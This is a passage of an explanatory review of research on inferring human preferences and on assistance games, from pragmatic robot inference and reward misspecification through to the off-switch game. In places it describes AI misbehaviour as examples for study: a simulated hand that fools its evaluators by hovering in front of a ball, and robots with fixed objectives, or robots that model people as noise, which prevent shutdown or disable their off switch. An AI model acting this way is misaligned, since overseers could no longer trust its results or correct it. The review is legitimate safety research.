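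Fisac and colleagues looked for a human policy and a robot interpretation that were consistent with each other, instead of stopping at the fourth step. The human still follows Boltzmann rationality, but the value Q of an action now depends on the robot's belief as well as on the state, because a robot that understands more will help more. The robot uses the resulting action probabilities to update its belief. Q depends on how the robot will update its belief, and the update depends on Q, so they solved for both together, starting at the last step of the game and working backwards. In this version the human sees the robot's move before choosing their own, and any errors the human makes in working out the robot's belief count as part of the noise.

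In one simulated kitchen, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes the human wants salad. At the second turn the human waits. Only the pragmatic robot infers the right recipe, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. The human acts the same way with the literal robot, so the different results come entirely from how the robots interpret those actions. With four possible recipes and beta at 5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot made the right dish 97 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for an expert human and a robot running standard IRL. With beta at 1, the human was too erratic for either method, and the rates were 29 and 24 per cent.

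Malik and colleagues found a similar signal in the sandwich-or-soup kitchen. The robot starts with meat. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. A cook working alone would have no reason to wait, but here preparing any sandwich ingredient would leave the robot unsure which meal the human wants, because the soup uses all of them too. Waiting doesn't delay the sandwich, because it takes three portions and the two of them can prepare four in two steps.

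### The limit on standard inference

A literal robot can be too cautious as well as slow. Elle Lazarski and Fisac show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that its belief can have an upper limit that no assumption about human rationality will raise.

In one example, the human and the robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. They have already stacked two. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The team gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block.

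A person who ignores the robot and wants the wide shape has to place their block at the side. If they want the tall shape, both positions are equally good, and they choose each half the time. Suppose the robot's prior belief in the wide shape is b and the human places a block at the side. The literal robot's new belief is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With a prior of 0.2, this is 0.4 / 1.2, or 0.33, if the robot assumes the human is perfectly rational. Assuming a noisier human lowers it. More generally, if k actions are equally good for the true goal and m for its only rival, and all k are among the m, the robot's belief in the true goal cannot rise from a prior of b to more than mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). The robot learns nothing when the two goals have the same best actions.

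The robot builds whichever shape it thinks more likely, so a belief of 0.33 leads it to put the last block on top and finish the tall shape. If the human tries placing a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Whenever the prior is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape can do nothing to get it. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the person can't correct its belief in time. (Whether a robot would let someone switch it off is a separate question.)

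Their solution is to go through the four steps once and stop. The pedagogic human works out the team's expected score for each placement, given how the literal robot would respond. Lazarski and Fisac let this imagined robot be noisy too. With its beta at 1 and a prior of 0.2, their formulas give the following scores:

| Human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
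| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A pedagogic human who always takes the better option places the block at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one, so each placement now indicates only one shape. After seeing a block at the side, the pragmatic robot assigns probability 1 to the wide shape, for any prior above zero. It then places its own block at the side, which completes the wide shape.

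The pedagogic human prefers one placement over the other only because the imagined literal robot is noisy and sometimes makes a lucky mistake. If that robot never slipped, it would finish the tall shape whatever the human did. Both placements would then score 0 for the wide shape and 2 for the tall one, and the human would have no reason to prefer either. The rarer the mistakes are, the smaller the preference, and the more precisely the human has to act on it. For low priors, the human's beta has to grow exponentially with the robot's. Even in the easy case in the table, a human beta of 2 gives the pragmatic robot a belief of only 0.42, which is too low to change what it builds. A beta of 5 gives 0.71 and a beta of 10 gives 0.95.

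Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is optimal for the whole game, however long, if the game is "action-separable". In such a game, the pedagogic human's best actions for each goal differ from those for every other goal, and the team does as well when the human has to signal the goal as it would if the robot had known it from the start. An algorithm can check both conditions and return the solution in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

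The class is narrow because it excludes games with more goals than human actions, such as a kitchen with six recipes and four possible actions, where some goals must share an action. It also excludes the office supplies game, where a person with a theta of 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to be understood. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work the case where one action narrows down the goals without settling on one. Their tests involved no human participants; they calculated the robots' beliefs in the block game over a range of priors and levels of human rationality. The literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approaches 1 as the human's rationality rises, even from a prior of 0.01.

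### When people do not teach

The pragmatic robot does well if the person is teaching, but a robot can be wrong about whether they are. In the grass example, a pragmatic robot draws too strong a conclusion from the pavement if the person is not teaching, and a literal robot draws too weak a conclusion if they are. Milli and Dragan asked which error is worse.

The block game gives a feel for the answer. Suppose that one person in five wants the wide shape, which is also the robot's prior, and that a teaching human and a pragmatic robot follow their conventions exactly. The chance of building the right shape is then:

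| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human ignores the robot | 80% | 60% |
| Human teaches | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot always ends up with the tall shape, which is right for four people in five. The pragmatic robot fails with people who want the tall shape but place their block at the side without meaning anything by it.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in every game with a shared payoff. A teaching human does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot's policy is the best response to teaching. With a literal robot, a teaching human does at least as well as a human who ignores the robot, because teaching is meant to improve on ignoring it. A human who ignores the robot does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot's policy is the best response to that human.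 It follows that a robot that takes a teacher literally never does worse than one that mistakes a non-teacher for a teacher.

They then had both robots guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one from the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had collected. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were trying to teach. The literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one with the people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, but the theory predicts that the pragmatic robot will be clearly more accurate with teachers, and it was when the teachers were simulated.

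Part of the explanation is that people differ, since the pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of the teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 30 per cent of the supposed teachers ignored the robot, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must depart from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

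A human model that predicts people better might seem the obvious repair. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted the teachers' actions far better than either alone, and its guesses did not improve. They also constructed a small example in which the better predictor is the worse guide. It has two goals and three possible demonstrations, two of which give the goal away under either model. One model makes the data four times as probable as the other does, but only by getting the frequency of a revealing demonstration right, which does not help the robot. On the ambiguous demonstration it does worse. (The example depends on a sample in which one goal is twice as common as the other, while the robot treats them as equally likely.)

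In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac reply that accuracy is not all that matters. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, whether or not its human model is right, which gives the person more control over the outcome and counteracts the overconfidence of literal robots. This is true in the block game. With the literal robot, people who want the wide shape never get it, whatever they learn about the robot. With the pragmatic robot, anyone can get either shape by learning one convention, but people who have not learned it are worse off. If more than half of people teach, the pragmatic robot also builds the right shape more often on average than the literal one. If 70 per cent teach, it would succeed 88 per cent of the time.

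That figure rests on the assumption that the other people teach exactly as the model predicts, and Milli and Dragan's data are evidence that they don't. The reply is strongest where a person uses the same robot long enough to learn how it interprets their teaching, and weaker where the robot meets strangers, who have had no chance to learn its conventions. Lazarski and Fisac did not test the reply in either case.

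In simulations, how the human behaves has mattered more than what the robot assumes. Malik and colleagues paired several simulated humans with several robots in a kitchen with four recipes. When the human taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time on average, even if the human was noisy. When the human ignored the robot, the rate was about 70 per cent for a rational human and 40 per cent for a noisy one. Changing how the robot modelled the human made less difference, with average success ranging from 66 to 77 per cent. One of the literal robots did perfectly with a rational teacher, as did the pragmatic robots.

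Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, report a seemingly opposite result. They had one simulated robot arm teach another to arrange blocks in 35 ways, and scored the learner on both inferring the goal and reaching it. With 100 demonstrations per goal, an ordinary teacher and learner scored 0.15. A better teacher alone raised this to 0.31, a pragmatic learner alone to 0.52, and both together to 0.62. But their pragmatic learner does not assume that the teacher is teaching. In training, it gets extra reward when it can recognise its own goals from its own movements, and it then uses this skill to infer the teacher's goals from the teacher's movements. It therefore avoids the mistake that Milli and Dragan warn about, but it needs the teacher to confirm whether each guess was right, which a robot in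 a CIRL game cannot count on.

Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on the human teacher and designing robots that are easier to teach. They think simpler robots may be better if people can predict what the robots will learn.

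## What happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong

A robot has the wrong human model if it mistakes an ordinary walk for a lesson, or a habit or false belief for a preference. One problem is identifiability. Many combinations of a reward function and a human model fit the same behaviour, so even a complete record of what a person does isn't enough to determine which combination is true. A separate problem is misspecification. Whatever human model the designers choose will differ from real people, and the robot may then get the reward function slightly or badly wrong.

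### One habit, three explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, so it includes the person's good sense as well as their biases and habits. To make the robot's job as easy as possible, they assume it already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. It only has to work out which planner and reward function produce that behaviour.

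Suppose someone has coffee every morning and never tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of coffee | Value of tea | How the person chooses | What the robot should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational coffee-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the better drink | Coffee |
| Anti-rational coffee-hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the worse drink | Tea |
| Creature of routine | 0 | 0 | Takes coffee regardless | Either |

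All three predict coffee tomorrow and on every later morning, so further watching can't separate them. Yet they give the robot different instructions.

The same trick works for any behaviour because, by Theorem 1, for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces the policy from the reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces this policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong combine this with an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the robot does, some reward function would make its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. With two drinks and values between −1 and 1, the largest loss is 2. A robot that chooses between the drinks by tossing a coin loses at most 1 on average, and no other policy has a better worst case.

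The coffee-hater also fits the Boltzmann formula if beta can be negative. Someone who prefers tea by 1 unit and has a beta of −2 picks coffee with probability 0.881, just like someone who prefers coffee by 1 unit and has a beta of 2. If the robot initially considers both betas equally likely, its belief that the person prefers coffee stays at 0.5 however many times the person picks coffee, even though it gets better at predicting the next drink.

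IRL has other ambiguities, but they are milder. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the robot doesn't need to detect the doubling. Some reward functions can't be distinguished in one environment, though the robot can tell them apart by watching a rational person act in many. But the ambiguity between reward and rationality can remain no matter how many environments the robot observes.

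### Why the simplest explanation is no help

The coffee-hater sounds absurd, but the robot can't rule it out by preferring simple explanations, as scientists do. Mindermann and Armstrong tested this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. An explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three explanations in the table add only a few instructions to such a description, so all three are among the simplest available. For the coffee-lover, the instructions are to give a value of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and then to pick the highest value.

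Simplicity can't even distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. In any explanation, putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

The true explanation is probably much longer. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such bias. Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this last step but leave it as a conjecture. All their results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code.

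### Assumptions that would break the tie

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply them. They compare this to David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is. They note that people judge each other's wishes and lapses all the time and often agree, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. They propose finding a minimal set of these assumptions.

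Most of IRL already relies on one. Boltzmann rationality with a positive beta rules out the coffee-hater, and it also counts against the creature of routine, because someone with no preference would choose at random. Owain Evans and colleagues assumed instead that people have particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. Another school, resource rationality, assumes that people make the best use of limited thinking time. Mindermann and Armstrong doubt that this could settle the matter, since it seems extremely hard to carry out and takes human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's. In a CIRL game, the assumption is in the definition of a solution, where the human is an optimal partner. (Measuring the person's state would need an assumption too, namely that the signal tracks what the person values.)

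Reward learning can still work despite the theorem, but the robot's conclusions depend on an assumption about the human that the behaviour it observes can't confirm. It therefore matters a great deal what happens when that assumption is slightly false.

### Small errors in the human model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct human model gives a nearly correct reward function. Their robot chooses the theta under which the observed actions are most probable. They measured the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real policy. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true theta.

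Their first result is that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred theta. For any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as one likes, and for whom the demonstrated actions are the most likely ones, but whose true theta the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half of the largest that any two thetas could produce.

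In one illustration, an action is a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are good if theta is near 1, and low numbers are good if it is near 0. The robot sees the person take a single action, 1, and infers that theta is close to 1. But this person greatly overrates a tiny range of actions around 1 when their theta is almost exactly 0. Their theta is in fact near 0, so the robot's estimate is off by almost the entire range.

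The sliver has to be so narrow that the person hardly ever acts in it. In the illustration, the quirk multiplies the weight of those actions by a billion, so the person could act in the sliver only about once in 2,000 times to keep the divergence down to 0.01. The robot happened to observe those rare actions. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because it puts the bias exactly where the data are, and they think it is unlikely in practice.

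Their second result is a guarantee:

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here θ̃ is the inferred theta, θ\* is the true one, and D is the divergence averaged over the states the person visits. The expected squared error is therefore at most proportional to D. To halve the bound on the distance itself, the designers would have to cut D to a quarter.

The guarantee requires that a single theta fits best and that both the real policy and the human model are "strongly log-concave" in theta, with c measuring how strongly. Roughly, this means that as a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that this condition can fail even in a grid of nine squares, because going up is best when theta is below 4 or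 above 6 but not in between.

They also bounded D for two common biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the world responds to actions. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are very large. With the five actions, top reward of 3 and discount factor of 0.98 from their grid experiments, the constant for false beliefs is 2 × 5 × 3 / 0.02², or 75,000. A bound this loose guarantees very little, so the case for optimism depends mainly on the experiments.

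In the grid experiments, a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer one worth 1. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted, but the robot assumed neither. The second task was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft, and theta was the position of the landing pad. The simulated players either misjudged the strength of the engines or had not finished learning the game. In every case the reward error grew steadily with the divergence.

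In the test with real people, Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled play of ten volunteers in Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's model of the human started as a near-perfect pilot. As the researchers blended in more of the imitation policy, the robot's estimate of the landing pad's position became steadily more accurate.

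This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The "real human" was an average of ten people, and the human model was improved by mixing in the correct answer. In practice, designers don't have the correct answer, and they could fix one bias while making another worse.

### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter test. They assumed unlimited data and asked which differences between the human model and the real person leave the robot's conclusion intact, whatever the true reward function is. The inferred reward function had to rank all policies in the same order as the true one, or at least have the same best policies.

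A robot that assumes people always act optimally makes no allowance for error, but one that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about beta and still rank every policy correctly. Suppose a person's real beta is 2 and they prefer coffee by 1 unit, but the robot assumes a beta of 5. After observing enough choices, it infers a preference of 0.4 units, since 5 × 0.4 = 2 × 1. It shrinks all the person's other preferences by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. This works only if the same beta applies to everything the person does. If they choose carefully in the kitchen and carelessly at the supermarket, the robot will overrate their kitchen preferences relative to their supermarket ones.

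If the robot only needs the best policy for the same environment, its assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational can be much less accurate. People can make mistakes in almost any pattern, as long as they take the best action in each situation more often than any other.

A third popular human model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a robot using this model can still rank all policies correctly if the weight on the bonus is wrong, but not if the model has any other error.

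None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the world responds to actions. The reason is potential shaping, which makes additions to the reward function that no behaviour can reveal. Suppose an addition gives 950 points for entering the kitchen and takes away 1,000 for leaving it. For someone with a discount factor of 0.95 who leaves one step later, the two cancel, because 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. If they stay longer, a penalty of 50 for each further step in the kitchen keeps the total at zero. This person therefore behaves the same with or without the addition.

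If the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.96, it calculates that leaving subtracts 960 points, so each short visit loses 10 points. If the points for entering and leaving were a thousand times larger, each visit would lose 10,000. Two people can therefore behave identically even though their reward functions, at the robot's discount factor, rank policies in very different orders. The robot draws the same inference about both, so it must be badly wrong about at least one.

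In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced a yes-or-no test, which can't distinguish a trivial error from a disastrous one, with a distance between reward functions. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike. They still found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

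They also criticise the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used to compare reward functions. If coffee is worth 100 in one reward function and 1 in another, and tea is worth 0 in both, the two functions are far apart but imply the same preferences. If coffee is instead worth 0.01 in one and −0.01 in the other, the distance is tiny but the functions rank the drinks in opposite orders. They also think Hong and colleagues assumed too much, since real data rarely single out one theta and nobody has shown that log-concavity usually holds.

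The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every reward function under consideration, including ones with absurd penalties for leaving the kitchen. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, the only unknown was a single number, such as the position of a landing pad, which could not encode a hidden penalty. Designers who can reduce theta to a few sensible features are closer to the mild case that Hong and colleagues tested. But reducing theta this way is another assumption about what people want, and it is much easier to defend for a landing pad than for human preferences in general.

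### Learning people's biases instead of assuming them

If fixed human models are wrong, the robot could perhaps use data to learn how people plan. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, using a differentiable planner, which is a neural network that acts as a planning algorithm and can be trained to match how a particular person plans. The theorem about coffee applies here too, so the method needs extra assumptions. One version starts with a near-rational planner and adjusts it. Another learns the planner from tasks where the reward is already known.

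In 2019, Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give better reward inference than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a much less exact planner than a conventional algorithm, and this hurt reward inference far more than the learning helped it. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, robots would need a compromise between learning from data and building in known biases. The loss came from the planning networks of the time, so better ones could reduce it, but they would still need the extra assumptions.

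A robot can learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one if it models the person's bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of the size of the rewards, so the robot learns nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. If the robot knows that the person is an optimist, it can tell from one step which reward they prefer. The effect is like teaching, although the optimist isn't trying to inform anyone.

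The human's irrationality is therefore useful only to a robot that has identified it. Behaviour is informative about theta when it varies with theta, and a bias can make it vary more.

### When people are wrong about the world

Many apparent biases are sensible plans based on false beliefs. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred people's beliefs about how the world responds from their actions. In their user study with Lunar Lander, the program searched 100 randomly drawn versions of the game's physics for those that would make the players' control inputs sensible. It could then help by translating each input into one that would have the intended effect in the real game. Of seven physical settings, the speed of the game mattered by far the most. The players were all trying to land, so the program only had to infer their beliefs, whereas a robot in a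 CIRL game has to infer the goal as well.

False beliefs are just as much of a problem when people judge a machine's work instead of demonstrating a task. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, so the evaluators approved and the machine got credit for a grasp it hadn't made.

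Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believes happened. If the evaluator thought that the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping. In their theory, the evaluator scores a piece of behaviour by multiplying the strength they perceive in each feature by how much they like that feature, then adding the results. A human belief model specifies the features, their true strengths and the strengths the evaluator would perceive. The robot knows this model and has to infer only how much the evaluator likes each feature.

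In the first example, a child named Alice rates four stories. The robot has to work out how much she likes rule-breaking (w₁), non-linear storytelling (w₂), scariness (w₃) and moral lessons (w₄).

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

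Story 2 gives w₂ + w₄ = 1 and story 4 gives 3w₂ + 2w₄ = 4, so w₂ is 2 and w₄ is −1. Story 1 then gives w₁ = −2 and story 3 gives w₃ = 1. Alice likes non-linear and scary stories and dislikes rule-breaking and morals. Four scores were enough because the four rows are linearly independent. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback determines the value of everything that could happen. This holds whenever the perceived features can be combined to reproduce the true features of every possible behaviour.

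In the next example, a person rates computer code, and the first feature is a security vulnerability. The only vulnerability is in a block of working code, and the person misses it. They believe none of the code has a vulnerability, so their scores contain no information about how much they dislike one. A reward function that gives the machine positive reward for vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly.

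To repair this, Lang and Forré add one more block, with a vulnerability that the person does notice. Suppose the person values working code at 1 and a vulnerability at −5. They score the new block −4 and the block with the hidden flaw 1. A robot that knows what they noticed subtracts 1 from −4 and gets −5, the correct penalty. A robot that assumes they noticed everything has two blocks with identical features but different scores. If it fits their average, −1.5, it concludes that a vulnerability is worth −2.5, half the true penalty. So people don't have to judge everything correctly, as long as the robot knows what they get wrong.

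Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the robot know the human's true belief model. They show that the robot can use a different model that "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can. If the substitute model is also complete, the robot still infers the right values. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI model, whose internal activity would supply the features. To estimate what a person would perceive, one could give the same AI model the same input with an instruction to think about it like a typical human evaluator.

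The paper describes this step as the most speculative part of the proposal. An AI model that imitates a person's mistakes in its answers may still represent the truth internally. Its internal features would then not match what the person perceives. The paper is theoretical and includes no test on people.

### An experiment on beliefs and feedback

The UK AI Security Institute's Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that alignment training depends on human judgements at every stage, but that the cognitive and social properties of those judgements remain "strikingly under-examined". For example, researchers had long assumed that false beliefs distort feedback on step-by-step tasks, but nobody had tested this, according to Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*.

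The 211 participants, mostly undergraduates at Arizona State University, helped plan routes for Elfie, an elf who wanted a cookie on the far side of a grid full of holes. The maps showed either dry grass or ice. Partway through, the experimenters randomly told each participant either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Elfie's goal was the same in both cases. Participants never saw her move, so they could not learn from the results. They then rated how likely she was to slip on a path beside the edge.

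After that they gave three types of feedback, with five scored rounds of each. They chose between two paths, dragged points to correct a path, and placed obstacles to interrupt Elfie and make her replan, a variant of an off-switch. The experimenters scored how close the resulting paths were to the best paths for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

The figures below are in standard deviations. Perceived risk is the rating of the path beside the edge. In the other rows, a negative number means feedback that suits stable ground better.

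| Effect of saying that the ground is stable | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Change in feedback by way of perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Remaining change in feedback | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the effect through perceived risk were −0.92 to −0.29 on grass and −0.55 to −0.15 on ice, so both exclude zero. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections, for instance, would probably not fix the problem.

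A robot that knows the ground is stable and assumes the participant knows it too will misinterpret these paths. If the participant loses 1 point per step and takes four extra steps to avoid the edge, the robot has to conclude that walking along the edge is at least as bad for them as losing 4 points. It would then keep making detours on safe ground, even though the participant only wanted to get the cookie quickly.

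The instructions shifted feedback by about one standard deviation, and the change in perceived risk accounts for 56 per cent of this on grass and 33 per cent on ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single rating did not capture. It may also reflect participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, although the instructions described the ground and never recommended a route. The experimenters randomised the instructions but could not randomise beliefs, so the evidence that perceived risk changed feedback is weaker than the evidence that the instructions did. False beliefs in real tasks will often be subtler than those produced by a notice about slippery ground.

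### What more data can fix

The table shows how strongly a robot believes that a person prefers coffee to tea, which is true. The robot initially considers the person equally likely to prefer either drink by 1 unit, and it assumes a beta of 2 unless the table gives another value. The person makes the same choice every morning.

| What happens | After 1 morning | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
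| The person takes coffee | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.99995 |
| The person takes coffee, but the robot thinks beta could equally be 2 or −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The person takes tea, wrongly thinking that the coffee has run out | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |

More data removes errors that come from chance, such as when someone who knows there is coffee absent-mindedly makes tea. It would also remove most of the damage in the adversarial example from Hong and colleagues. Someone who behaves unexpectedly once in 2,000 times behaves as the robot expects the other 1,999, so a long record would bring the inferred theta back towards the truth.

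Skalse and Abate identify the errors that remain with unlimited data. A wrong beta distorts only the scale of the inferred reward. If the robot assumes the wrong discount factor or doesn't know that the human holds a false belief, more data makes it more certain but not more accurate, as in the last row of the table.

Interaction could help, since a person who sees the robot walk safely along the edge may stop worrying. Shaheen and colleagues point out that CIRL and similar methods could correct some false beliefs this way, but that a cautious person may never let the robot try the path that would prove them wrong. People also tend to keep their beliefs about risk despite contrary evidence.

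A different kind of data can resolve the ambiguity when more of the same kind can't. An evaluator's response to one block of code with a vulnerability they notice shows whether they object to vulnerabilities, which their responses to a thousand blocks with hidden ones would not. With the tea-drinker, the robot could ask whether they know there is coffee in the cupboard.

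## When an uncertain robot accepts correction

A robot with a false human model can become increasingly certain of the wrong reward function, and at some point people will want to stop it. If its objective is fixed, it has a reason to prevent them, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether uncertainty about the objective would remove this reason. AI researchers usually call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses the term more narrowly.

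### Act, switch off or wait

The off-switch game is a small CIRL game. The robot has one action in mind, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the human a say. This earns U.
- It can switch itself off, which earns 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which earns U, or switches it off, which earns 0.

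Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human lets it go ahead only when the action is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting for a rational human is never worse than the other two options, whatever the robot believes. The human stops the action if U is negative, which makes the result 0, and allows it if U is positive. The average result therefore can't be lower than 0 or the average of U, which is what acting earns. This is Theorem 1 of the paper, which also shows that waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a very confident robot should wait, though it gains less. If it is 90 per cent sure that the action is good, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth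 8.

The argument works only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning disabled the waiting robot half the time, regardless of whether its plan was good, waiting would be worth 1 in the first example and acting would still be worth 2. A robot that models people as a random hazard like this has no reason to leave its off switch working.

The argument for waiting also assumes that asking doesn't burden the person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits this point to 2022 work by Freedman and Gleave. The robot that is 90 per cent sure gains only 1 point by waiting, so it should act without asking if the interruption leaves the person worse off by more than 1 point.

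### People who make mistakes

If the human errs with probability e, by blocking a good action or allowing a bad one, then waiting in the first example is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. Waiting is better than acting only if e is below 0.4.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Waiting | The robot waits if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
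| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the limit on e is the robot's own chance of being wrong. The robot defers to people it expects to be wrong less often than it is. A robot that is completely certain defers only to someone who never errs (Corollary 1 of the paper).

Boltzmann-rational people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Someone with a beta of 0.2 judges an action worth +10 or −10 correctly with probability 0.881, the same as in the coffee-and-tea example, because 0.2 × 10 = 2 × 1. With that error rate of 0.119, a robot with a confidence of 0.6 would wait for this person, but one with a confidence of 0.9 would not.

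Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on U. This gain is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when those decisions follow U more closely. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

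Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Designers also can't make a robot safe just by making it as uncertain as possible, because it would have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

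*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds similar results in a later version of the game, where the human sends a signal about their preferences and the robot uses it to estimate the value of its action. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. Otherwise, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

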